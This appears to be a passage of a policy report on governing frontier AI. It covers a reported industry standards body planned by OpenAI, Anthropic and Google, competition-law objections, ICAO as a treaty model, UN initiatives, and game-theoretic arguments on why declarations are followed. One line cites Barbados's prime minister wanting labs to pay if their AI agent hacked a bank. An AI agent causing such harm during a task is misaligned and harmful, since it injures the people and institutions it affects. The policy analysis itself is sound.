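For chief executive, the group considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House. The shortlist for chair included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano. Christiano advises CAISI, the government tester, and sits on the board of the foundation of OpenAI, one of the companies under test.

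Accounts differ on how far the recruitment had gone. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. 李's Chinese summary of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says more cautiously that the group had not formally contacted some of the people on the list.

The companies have confirmed much less than this. On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis had recommended his plan again three days earlier. The reports of the name, the candidates, the timetable and the decision to go ahead without the government all come from unnamed sources. By early December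 the companies had apparently not announced a launch.

### Why Washington stepped back

The companies first wanted federal oversight. According to the unnamed sources, the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds that it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. White House officials then told the three companies to reach an agreement within the industry before the government became involved.

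This put the companies in an awkward position, because the firms that most disliked regulation could now delay it by refusing to agree. The government had also restricted Anthropic's models in June with no established procedure for releasing them, and OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners that officials had vetted. After this experience, a predictable test run by the industry's own experts would naturally appeal to the companies.

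On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord, a text that more of the industry could accept. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump promised to name someone to oversee the arrangement. SAFA could supply the standards those auditors lack, but Meta and Nvidia would first have to accept a text from their rivals.

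### Expertise, speed and loopholes

The best argument for the plan is that the companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models and have seen failures that outsiders have not. An authority could also move faster than European standards bodies, which have spent more than three years on AI standards. A committee of the main developers could change a test in weeks, although setting up the committee has taken longer than that.

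A private standard might also gain legal effect without a new federal law. If OpenAI wrote a SAFA test into the safety framework it publishes under California's law and then skipped the test, the state could seek a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might also act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in August that its AI enforcement focused on companies whose products fell short of their marketing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

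But a company can decline a purely voluntary test. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, although it had usually given the institute early access. If one of SAFA's founders can skip a government test, there is little reason to expect a less willing company to take a private one.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told TechCentral that when compliance is voluntary, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He said the Basel Committee's standards, by contrast, worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. This slightly overstates the Committee's success, given the delays to Basel III, but bank supervisors can at least enforce the rules they adopt. SAFA would have no equivalent body to enforce its standards.

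Companies could partly fill this gap with contracts. Fladgate also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. Competitors have a strong incentive to find each other's faults, but two companies that test each other repeatedly may learn to be lenient. The agreement also would not cover models before they go on sale.

### Rivals and open models

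Smaller companies worry that the largest developers will write rules that only they can afford to follow. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a small group of companies writing them. Cohere competes with these labs, so it has a commercial interest of its own. But it later signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that Gomez was serious about accepting some rules.

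Supporters reply that the rules would spare small developers. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and few start-ups would meet Anthropic's spending threshold. These exemptions would protect most start-ups today, but a company about to catch up would lose them just as it became a serious competitor. SAFA would also set the benchmarks.

Developers of open models release the parameters for anyone to download, so nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. That is a strong reason to test these models before release, but a rule requiring developers to control them afterwards would in effect ban open release. According to 李, the planners did not expect Meta or most open-source developers to be in the first round of evaluations, though their models could qualify later. These developers would therefore want a say in the rules now, before they have to follow them.

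### The competition-law objection

Rivals that make rules together risk violating American competition law. In September Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that developers could discuss safety and coordinate a slower pace. Ferguson replied a few days later that if companies want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they wanted barriers against challengers, though The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that this was his personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later attributed much the same view to the administration.

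Lehane said that the three companies needed no waiver to talk about safety. Several antitrust experts agreed that existing law leaves room for cooperation against catastrophic risks, and pointed out that the authorities already allow companies to share information on cybersecurity. The experts are probably right about sharing test methods, but agreeing to release products more slowly is much riskier legally. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous.

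FINRA avoids most of these problems because courts often treat the SEC's supervision as a substitute for antitrust law. A private authority would be more exposed. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange told its members to cut their direct lines to Harold Silver, a Dallas broker, and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court ruled for Silver in 1963, partly because the SEC had no power to review what the exchange had done. If SAFA refused, without a fair hearing, to certify a rival's model, it could face a similar lawsuit.

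Companies can also misuse a standards body from the inside. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join an American fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390. Many state and local governments routinely wrote the code into law, so the vote could keep a competing product out of buildings across the country. In *Allied Tube* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the steel makers had no immunity from antitrust law.

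SAFA could reduce the danger by giving rivals, users and independent experts enough votes to outweigh its founders. A 2004 statute limits the antitrust damages that a standards organisation faces if it registers with the authorities and uses open, balanced procedures with a right of appeal. This limit does not cover the companies that take part. Hearings and appeals would also slow SAFA's work.

### Developers outside the United States

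Hassabis wants the rules to apply wherever a model comes from, but he does not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models for testing. The United States could stop American cloud companies from offering an untested Chinese model, but it could do little to stop people elsewhere from downloading one. TechCentral reports that Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, thinks broad access is the way to achieve security, and that he released his latest model openly.

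An American test might still be useful without China, since it would cover many of the most capable models and other governments could copy it. But those governments would have little influence over its content. TechCentral points out that no African government would have a say in Hassabis's body, even though the body could determine which models reach African markets. Control of SAFA, as reported, would be even narrower, because three companies would choose its leaders.

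The three founding companies also differ in their international commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in the Paris call to develop and follow common technical standards, but Google did not sign. Hassabis, who stopped running Google's AI work in August to spend more time on policy, was still calling for international standards on 4 December. That day, King Charles III launched a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), executives from all three companies attended, and the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

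## Treaty bodies: civil aviation and the call for a UN institution on frontier AI

A standards body set up by three American companies could do little more than advise foreign governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can make rules for governments because those governments agreed to let it. Delegates from 52 countries negotiated its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, in about five weeks in late 1944, and ICAO now has 193 member states.

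### How a rule for aircraft takes effect

The Convention contains few technical rules. In Article 37, governments promise to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable and give ICAO the job of writing the standards. Specialists draft a standard, a commission of aviation experts reviews it, and every member government can comment. The ICAO Council, made up of 36 governments elected by the members for three-year terms, then adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote. The process usually takes about two years.

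Members then have at least three months to object. Under Article 90, the standard takes effect unless a majority of all members register their disapproval, which has apparently never happened. A government that says nothing has therefore accepted the rule. An ordinary treaty amendment, by contrast, usually binds only the states that ratify it.

A government can still opt out of a standard under Article 38 if it finds the standard impracticable or thinks it needs a different rule, but it must notify ICAO, which informs the other member states. No government can opt out over the high seas, where Article 12 applies ICAO's rules of the air without exceptions, so the Council legislates, in a small way, for the air above most of the world's oceans.

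ICAO can be slow. In 1996 a Saudi airliner and a Kazakh cargo plane collided near Delhi, killing 349 people, and the Kazakh crew's weak English contributed to the accident. ICAO adopted a minimum level of language skill for pilots and controllers in 2003 and gave them until 2008 to reach it. Many countries missed the deadline, so ICAO's members gave countries with a published plan another three years.

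The ICAO Council can also act within weeks. An annex to the Convention requires states to follow a manual of detailed rules on dangerous cargo, which the Council can amend without the full procedure. In February 2016 it banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger planes from 1 April. An AI treaty could likewise put the duty to test in a text that is hard to change, and the tests themselves in a separate text that is easy to amend.

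### Why governments comply when they may opt out

Governments mostly comply with ICAO's minimum standards because they want their airlines to be able to land abroad. Suppose Kenya certifies an aircraft and licenses its pilots. Under Article 33, Britain must recognise the certificate and licences if Kenya's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. Kenya can choose weaker requirements, but Britain may then turn the aircraft away, and the Kenyan airline may lose its route to London.

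Countries also follow ICAO standards because it is convenient. A pilot who lands in four countries in a week needs the same signals and procedures in each, and having a common procedure often matters more than which one it is. Countries do depart from the standards when they have strong reasons to, and the United States publishes a long list of its differences.

Jianyun Huang, a Chinese legal scholar, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that ICAO needed no sanctions, mainly because the Article 38 duty to report differences from its standards let governments see what the others were doing, which created a habit of compliance. He seems to overstate the effect of that duty, because for decades many governments neither met the standards nor reported that they fell short, and nobody checked.

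That changed when access to foreign airports was at stake. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration began assessing whether foreign governments supervised their airlines to ICAO standards. Airlines from a country that fails cannot add routes to the United States. ICAO started its own compulsory audits in 1999. Its auditors examine a government's laws, inspectors and licensing, while the government supervises the airlines.

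A poor ICAO audit result can lead other countries to restrict a state's airlines. ICAO's auditors visited Thailand in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in how it licensed airlines. That spring, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and in December the United States barred them from opening new American routes. Thailand had to re-examine its airlines, and ICAO did not withdraw its warning until October 2017.

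Recognition also requires trust in whoever issued the certificate. Other countries had relied on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the plane within a day, and most other countries grounded it before the American regulator did. European officials then insisted on reviewing the design themselves.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

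*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization based partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization. Governments would agree on minimum standards for overseeing frontier AI, and each would regulate the developers on its own territory. The organization would certify countries whose oversight met the standards, rather than certifying companies or models.

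The certificate would matter because participating governments would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. After some lead time, enforcing these restrictions would become a condition of certification.

This last condition gives each government a reason to enforce the restrictions itself, whereas governments are normally tempted to leave enforcing international rules to others. A government that stopped enforcing the restrictions would lose its own certificate, so governments that wanted to drop them would have to do it together.

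The plan also tries to protect industrial secrets. National regulators would deal with the companies, so a country with leading laboratories would not have to admit foreign inspectors, as it might under a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Poorer countries could ask the organization to monitor companies for them. Military AI would stay outside the system. (Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, and another, Anka Reuel, later helped to draft the EU's code of practice.)

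Trager and colleagues took two other organizations as models, one of which was the International Maritime Organization. Its member governments agree on safety rules for ships, and inspectors in foreign ports check that ships follow them. Under the main shipping treaties, inspectors must not treat ships from countries outside the treaty more favourably, so a shipowner can't escape the rules by registering a ship in a country that never joined. This shows how a treaty can affect companies whose own government has refused it.

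The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no treaty. It publishes recommendations, grades countries on them and lists those with serious weaknesses. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being listed reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. In 2016 the Task Force's reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying companies' real owners, but the Task Force never listed it. An AI organization might find it just as hard to refuse a certificate to its most powerful member.

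### Problems with the certificate

The import ban would be hard to apply. An airport can identify a plane's country of registration, but a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a washing machine. The ban would be more practical for products that contain a model or for direct access to one. Like the treaty on technical barriers to trade, a ban on goods would not cover much of the AI industry, which sells services.

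Trager and colleagues devote an appendix to whether their restrictions would comply with trade law. A dispute over shrimp suggests that they could. The United States had banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against how the scheme was run, because the United States expected other governments to adopt essentially the American programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme. An AI certificate would probably be safer from a trade-law challenge if every country could apply for it and meet the standard in its own way.

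The plan also relies on governments already agreeing on what good oversight is. In 1944 they had decades of flights and accidents to learn from, but there is no comparable record for frontier AI. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this by making certification depend on sufficient consensus about the standards. They thought governments could settle the organization's structure within six months of a summit and leave the standards for later. More than three years after they published the plan, governments are still discussing whether to explore an institution.

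Later work has addressed questions the plan left open. Harack, Trager and others returned to verification in 2025 with a long study of how states could check one another's claims about AI without revealing secrets. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) discusses the end of an agreement, a subject that had received little attention. He imagines that NATO's members and China agree to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and asks when they should raise the cap.

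The arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed mainly explain how one country can leave, and none specifies conditions under which the whole treaty ends. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organization works out the conditions for safe development. He would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances and suggests four months' notice, whereas the Chicago Convention requires a year. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so signatories would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began catching up.

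Finke also considers letting a council of experts decide when to relax the limit. He thinks governments might be reluctant to join on those terms, since they could disagree with the council about which dangers matter or how cautious to be. ICAO partly avoids this problem by having governments vote on its experts' recommendations.

### The Call for Control

Some governments now want a similar institution for frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president launched with Norway's prime minister on 21 September, asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including compulsory tests before release, and to give qualified outsiders enough access to evaluate their models. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and it asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards,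 enable verification and convene states when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

The 22 first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission:

| Region | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Denmark, Estonia, Finland (its president and prime minister), Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| Rest of Europe | European Commission, Germany, Ireland, Moldova, Netherlands, Spain |
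| Asia and the Middle East | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Other | Australia, Canada |

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the Call. Russia did not sign either, so none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council did. The Call remained open, and by 21 November it had the support of 32 states and the Commission, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

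The Call creates no agency and names no thresholds. The proposed institution would have to declare when a model had crossed a threshold, which might be its most delicate task. Under the EU's code, each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. But a body that could summon governments because of one company's model would need criteria written by someone else and guaranteed access to the company's test results.

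Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but the agency's safety standards for power stations are mostly advisory. The Call seems to propose one body that would write safety standards and help verify that people follow them, which makes ICAO the closer model.

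### Bridgetown and Paris

At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The hosts issued a more modest call that day, asking members to begin discussions, according to dpa-AFX.

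The framework would include coordinated testing, minimum transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. HeadTopics reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described it as a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems. The framework would not be a treaty or a regulation. Guterres wanted compatible national approaches, with comparable assessments and common terms, rather than one approach for everyone, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). This is closer to the AI institutes' advisory guidance than to the Chicago Convention.

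Many countries would need help before they could use even a voluntary framework. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. Guterres has proposed a fund with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no donors named in the summit's declaration and no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue most of the one-year plan.

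Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted the right to switch off a model to be a condition of buying it, and a laboratory to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. A small country would have trouble negotiating such terms alone, but a developer would find them much harder to refuse if a hundred countries insisted on them together. This is one of the better practical arguments for a treaty.

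Emmanuel Macron also wants to use market access, and argued in a video message to the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. The Paris Call began with six governments and ten companies, and Macron now counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX. The Paris Call is voluntary so far. France probably could not impose the condition alone, because the AI Act already governs which models developers may sell across the EU.

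### A divided vote at the UN

The day after the summit, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though Russian outlets counted 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

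The title of Russia's draft resolution referred to support for the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, and Brazil, China and India among the supporters. The 13-point text excluded military uses. It affirmed the UN's central role in discussing AI and called for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. It also sought wider access for developing countries and opposed letting a few companies and states monopolise AI, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

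The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was meant to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural. The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov dismissed the Western arguments as pretexts for delaying important decisions.

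The draft did not propose an international safety body or set any safety test, so the vote does not show who supports such a body. Norway voted against the draft two months after launching the Call for Control, and Canada, another signatory, also opposed it. Mexico voted in favour but asked everyone to respect the existing mandates of the scientific panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part in the next dialogue. The vote shows how easily a UN negotiation on AI can turn into a dispute about access to technology and about who sponsored the text.

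### Washington, Beijing and the Security Council

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same week, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

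The Security Council is the closest thing to a world legislature, because its decisions can bind every UN member. In 2004 it required all members to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. In principle it could require them to make developers test frontier models. But the United States, like the other four permanent members, can veto a resolution, and its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

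An American diplomat had already taken this position in February, when the Assembly appointed the scientific panel. She said that her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. The worry is reasonable, since each country has one vote in most UN bodies, but it is a better argument for choosing voting rules carefully than for having no institution. ICAO, for example, still writes useful rules about runways even though it has had authoritarian members from the start.

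China, by contrast, asked the Council for restrictions and close cooperation. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly, CNews reports. In July 2025 China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to host it in Shanghai. A year later Huang was still discussing what form it should take. He would start with a general treaty and add more specific protocols as governments reached agreement. His version would set binding safety standards, run a facility for evaluating frontier models and pay for technology transfers to poorer countries.

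Those transfers could attract many governments that have no frontier developers and want access to AI more than they want it tested. But a government that depended on China for computing power might hesitate to criticise a Chinese model, just as one that depended on American companies might hesitate to criticise theirs. Before trusting a certificate from Shanghai, other countries would have good reason to ask who appointed the evaluators.

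The United States and China are talking directly about AI. Axios reported that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Beijing prefers the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Center on International Cooperation describes the incident agreement as narrow. It sets no safety standard, but the two governments will need some shared idea of which incidents to report.

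Other countries might then adopt the United States and China's definition, since most frontier models come from these two. The Basel Accord grew in a similar way out of a bilateral agreement between the United States and Britain. But those two were close allies with banks in each other's financial centres, while the United States and China each suspect the other would use a common rule to get ahead.

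### Consent, delay and refusal

The best argument for a treaty body is that governments would agree in advance on how rules are made. ICAO can adopt a standard without asking 193 parliaments to ratify it, and a country that ignores the standard cannot claim that outsiders imposed it. A treaty could also include countries that use frontier AI but don't develop it. Barbados has no seat on the Basel Committee and would have none on the companies' Standards Authority, but it would have a vote in an organization like ICAO. Developers would benefit if every member accepted the results of a single set of tests.

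Delay is a problem for treaty bodies, but some have been set up within a few years. Governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in weeks, and it entered into force in 1947. The IAEA opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. Even four years is a long time for frontier AI, and the new organization would then have to write its standards. Governments could shorten the wait by applying some standards provisionally while they negotiated. It would help more if the leading power wanted the treaty, as the United States did in both cases.

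American refusal is the harder problem, because people in nearly every country use American AI models. An AI treaty without American participation would have to deal with American developers from the start. Supporters of going ahead without the United States can point out that ICAO worked without the Soviet Union, which stayed out until 1970, but Soviet airliners carried a small share of the world's international passengers.

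Certification by country would then work badly. If the organization refused to certify the United States, its members would have to restrict the models that their hospitals, banks and ministries use, and Washington could retaliate with tariffs, as it did over hormone-treated beef. Most governments would probably look for a way to avoid this. If the organization certified the United States even though it lacked adequate national rules, the certificate would mean very little.

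The shipping treaties suggest a more promising approach, in which members apply the common tests to any company that wants to sell to them, even if its government has not joined. American developers already accept European obligations on this basis. The pressure on them would grow as more countries took part, but so would the harm to each member from losing a model its economy relied on.

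## Why some declarations were followed and others were not

None of the declaring bodies could legislate for the world, but some of their texts changed what governments and companies did and others mostly changed what they said. Nine of them compare as follows:

| Declaring body | Mandate | Method | What gave the text effect | Who resisted | Time to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatise writers on fishing boats | None, though some had official ties | Collected what governments and navies had done | US Supreme Court used them as evidence of custom | Britain at times; three dissenting justices | Nearly 500 years from the first royal order to the judgment |
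| International Law Commission | UN General Assembly | Rapporteurs' drafts, revised after governments' comments | Courts applied the articles as custom | States that disliked particular articles | 17 years for the necessity rule; 46 to finish the text |
| Red Cross study | Conference of governments and Red Cross societies | Researchers collected practice in nearly 50 countries | Its published evidence | United States | Ten years to write; still disputed a year later |
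| Tallinn Manual (sovereignty rule) | None from states | Unanimous experts, after talks with governments | States adopted the wording in their own positions | Britain | Two years to the first detailed positions; meaning still disputed |
| Codex | Two UN agencies | Scientists recommend, governments adopt | WTO treaties | European Union | 32 years from first meeting to trade treaty |
| Basel Committee | Central bank governors | Consensus among supervisors | Members' own banking rules | Banks; later the US and EU, by delaying | About four years for the 1988 Accord; Basel III incomplete |
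| EU code of practice | AI Act | Appointed chairs drafted, nearly 1,000 people took part | Duties and fines under the Act | Meta | 21 signatories in about 14 months |
| FINRA | US federal law | Staff draft, board and SEC approve | Compulsory membership | Alpine Securities | Usually 45 days for SEC approval |
| ICAO | Chicago Convention | Specialists draft, Council adopts | The treaty, and the risk of losing foreign routes | Countries slow to test pilots' English | About two years to adopt; up to eight more to comply on English |

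These times are only a rough guide because they measure different things. FINRA's rules take effect quickly because Congress had already required brokers to join FINRA, not because of how the rules are drafted. Still, most of the texts that gained acceptance within a few years already had a body ready to enforce them. The Tallinn Manual was an exception, and states mainly accepted its wording.

### How an announcement can settle a dispute

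McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, describes how a law could influence behavior without penalties, which are economists' usual explanation for obedience. If drivers had no idea which side of the road to use, a government could solve the problem by announcing a side, even if everyone knew the police would never enforce it. Each driver would expect the others to follow the announcement, and would then have a selfish reason to follow it too.

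The announcement makes one side of the road a focal point. McAdams takes this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place or time. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon.

Driving is an easy case because nobody cares which side wins. Regulators usually do care. Suppose Canada and South Korea each have a method for testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks. Each would like both countries to use its own method, which its staff already know. But if the methods differ, developers have to run two sets of tests, and neither regulator can rely on the other's results. Say a regulator gets 2 if both use its own method, 1 if both use the other's, and 0 if the methods differ. With Canada's payoff first:

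| | South Korea uses the Canadian method | South Korea uses the Korean method |
|---|---|---|
| Canada uses the Canadian method | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Canada uses the Korean method | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Once both use the same method, neither gains by switching alone. But if they have to choose without knowing what the other will do, one solution is for each to pick its own method two-thirds of the time. They then match in only four cases out of nine, and each gets two-thirds of a point on average. Suppose a well-known body publicly recommends the Korean method. If Canada expects South Korea to follow the recommendation, it gets 1 point by following it too and 0 by refusing. Canada doesn't get its favourite method, but 1 point is more than the two-thirds it could expect without the recommendation.

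Real regulators can talk to each other, but each may then insist on its own method and wait for the other to give in. McAdams thinks a focal point still matters here, because it strengthens the position of whoever proposes the outcome that both sides already expect.

Some experiments suggest that recommendations help people coordinate, but are less effective when they keep favouring one side. In one study McAdams describes, two players had to match each other's choice among three equally good options, and a recommendation from the experimenters raised the success rate from 40 to 98 per cent. In another version, the players could split money equally (5 each) or unequally (7 and 3). More than half ignored an arbiter who recommended the same unequal split every time, but everyone eventually followed one who alternated between the two players. An AI standards body that always recommended American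 test methods might lose followers in a similar way.

People may follow an announcement even when its source has no authority. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) gave players with conflicting interests a message that named one outcome. The message tended to produce that outcome even when players knew it had been picked at random. A human adviser had a significantly stronger effect than the random process only if the experimenters had chosen the adviser on merit. Expertise may therefore help a declaring body partly by giving everyone a reason to expect that others will listen.

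McAdams thinks an announcement has to be widely known and stand out. If three systems of measurement each have many supporters, one more endorsement changes nothing unless it comes from an unusual source. A new set of AI principles would probably struggle to stand out. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) reports that companies and civil society groups had already issued 84 such statements by 2019. Codex does not have this problem in food safety, because the trade treaty names it.

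Ginsburg and McAdams, in *Adjudicating in anarchy*, use the theory to explain why governments often obey international courts that cannot punish them. Imagine two states that claim the same island. Each wants it but would rather lose it than go to war, so each should stand firm if it expects the other to back down, and back down if it expects the other to fight. Once a court awards the island to one of them, both have reason to expect the winner to stand firm, so the loser has reason to back down. A ruling can also help states that already follow a convention but disagree about what it requires or about the facts.

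### When each gains by cutting safety

Suppose Canada and South Korea have now settled on one method, but each is tempted to waive the test so that developers will release their models there first. The payoffs might look like this, again with Canada's first:

| | South Korea requires the test | South Korea waives the test |
|---|---|---|
| Canada requires the test | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Canada waives the test | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

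If South Korea requires the test, Canada gets 3 by requiring it too and 4 by waiving it. If South Korea waives it, Canada gets 0 by requiring it and 1 by waiving it. Each country does better by waiving the test whatever the other does, so both waive it and get 1, when they could have had 3 each by requiring it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An announcement that both countries should require the test is now useless, because even if Canada fully believed that South Korea would obey, Canada could get 4 by waiving the test. The payoffs have to change. If other countries refused models that Canada had approved without a test, and this lowered Canada's payoff by 2, then waiving would bring it 2 instead of 4, or minus 1 instead of 1. Requiring the test would be the better choice in both cases.

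Frontier AI involves both coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas. Governments that want to compare incident reports need a common scale, and most would rather use somebody else's than have none. Delaying a profitable model until it passes a test is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Bank capital standards also involved both problems, and the fear of losing business in New York and London probably did more than the Basel Committee's announcement to stop countries from undercutting one another.

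Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can punish anyone who cuts corners, and outsiders can join in the punishment. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) points out that this turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a coordination problem, because the punishers have to agree on what deserves punishment. A public declaration can help them agree.

### One institution to judge, many to enforce

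For several hundred years medieval Iceland had courts but no police or sheriffs to carry out their judgments. McAdams recounts that the winner's relatives had to carry them out, by force if necessary. A judgment made it easier for the winner to rally allies and for the loser's friends to stay out of the dispute.

In *What is Law?* (2011), the economist and lawyer Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast turn this division of labour into a general theory. They treat an order as legal if people mostly avoid conduct that an identifiable institution has deliberately classed as wrongful, and if wrongdoers face some penalty. Ordinary people can impose the penalties without a government, provided they act together.

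Their model has one seller and two buyers who pay in advance. Suppose the price is $10 and it costs the seller $6 to deliver what it promised. Cheating one buyer saves the seller $6. If only that buyer refuses to deal with the seller next time, the seller loses $4 of profit, so cheating still pays. If both buyers refuse, it loses $8, and cheating doesn't pay. (This ignores the fact that future profits are worth a little less than present ones.)

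In the model, the two buyers have different ideas of what the seller owes them, and neither knows what the other thinks. They therefore need an institution that tells both of them when the seller has done wrong. A buyer joins a boycott over a wrong done to the other because staying out would suggest that the institution's rules no longer suited this buyer. The other buyer would then give up boycotting too, and the seller could cheat either of them. For much the same reason, a country might suspend an unsafe AI model that had harmed only foreigners.

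Such an institution must give clear answers, and it must be the only one whose answers count. If Canada followed one body and South Korea another, one country might suspend a developer while the other did nothing, and each could take the other's decision as a sign that cooperation had ended. The rules also have to protect everyone whose help in punishing is essential. Hadfield and Weingast call this condition generality, and they base it on the need for that help rather than on fairness, so if two rich buyers can deter the seller by themselves, the rules can ignore a poor third buyer.

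Hadfield and Weingast also expect the institution to be neutral and its reasoning to give the same answer whoever applies it. It should work in public and let people explain circumstances it could not have foreseen. Its classifications also have to be stable, because a buyer who gives up a purchase today wants to know that the same rule will still protect it years from now, while a seller only needs to know the rule before it acts.

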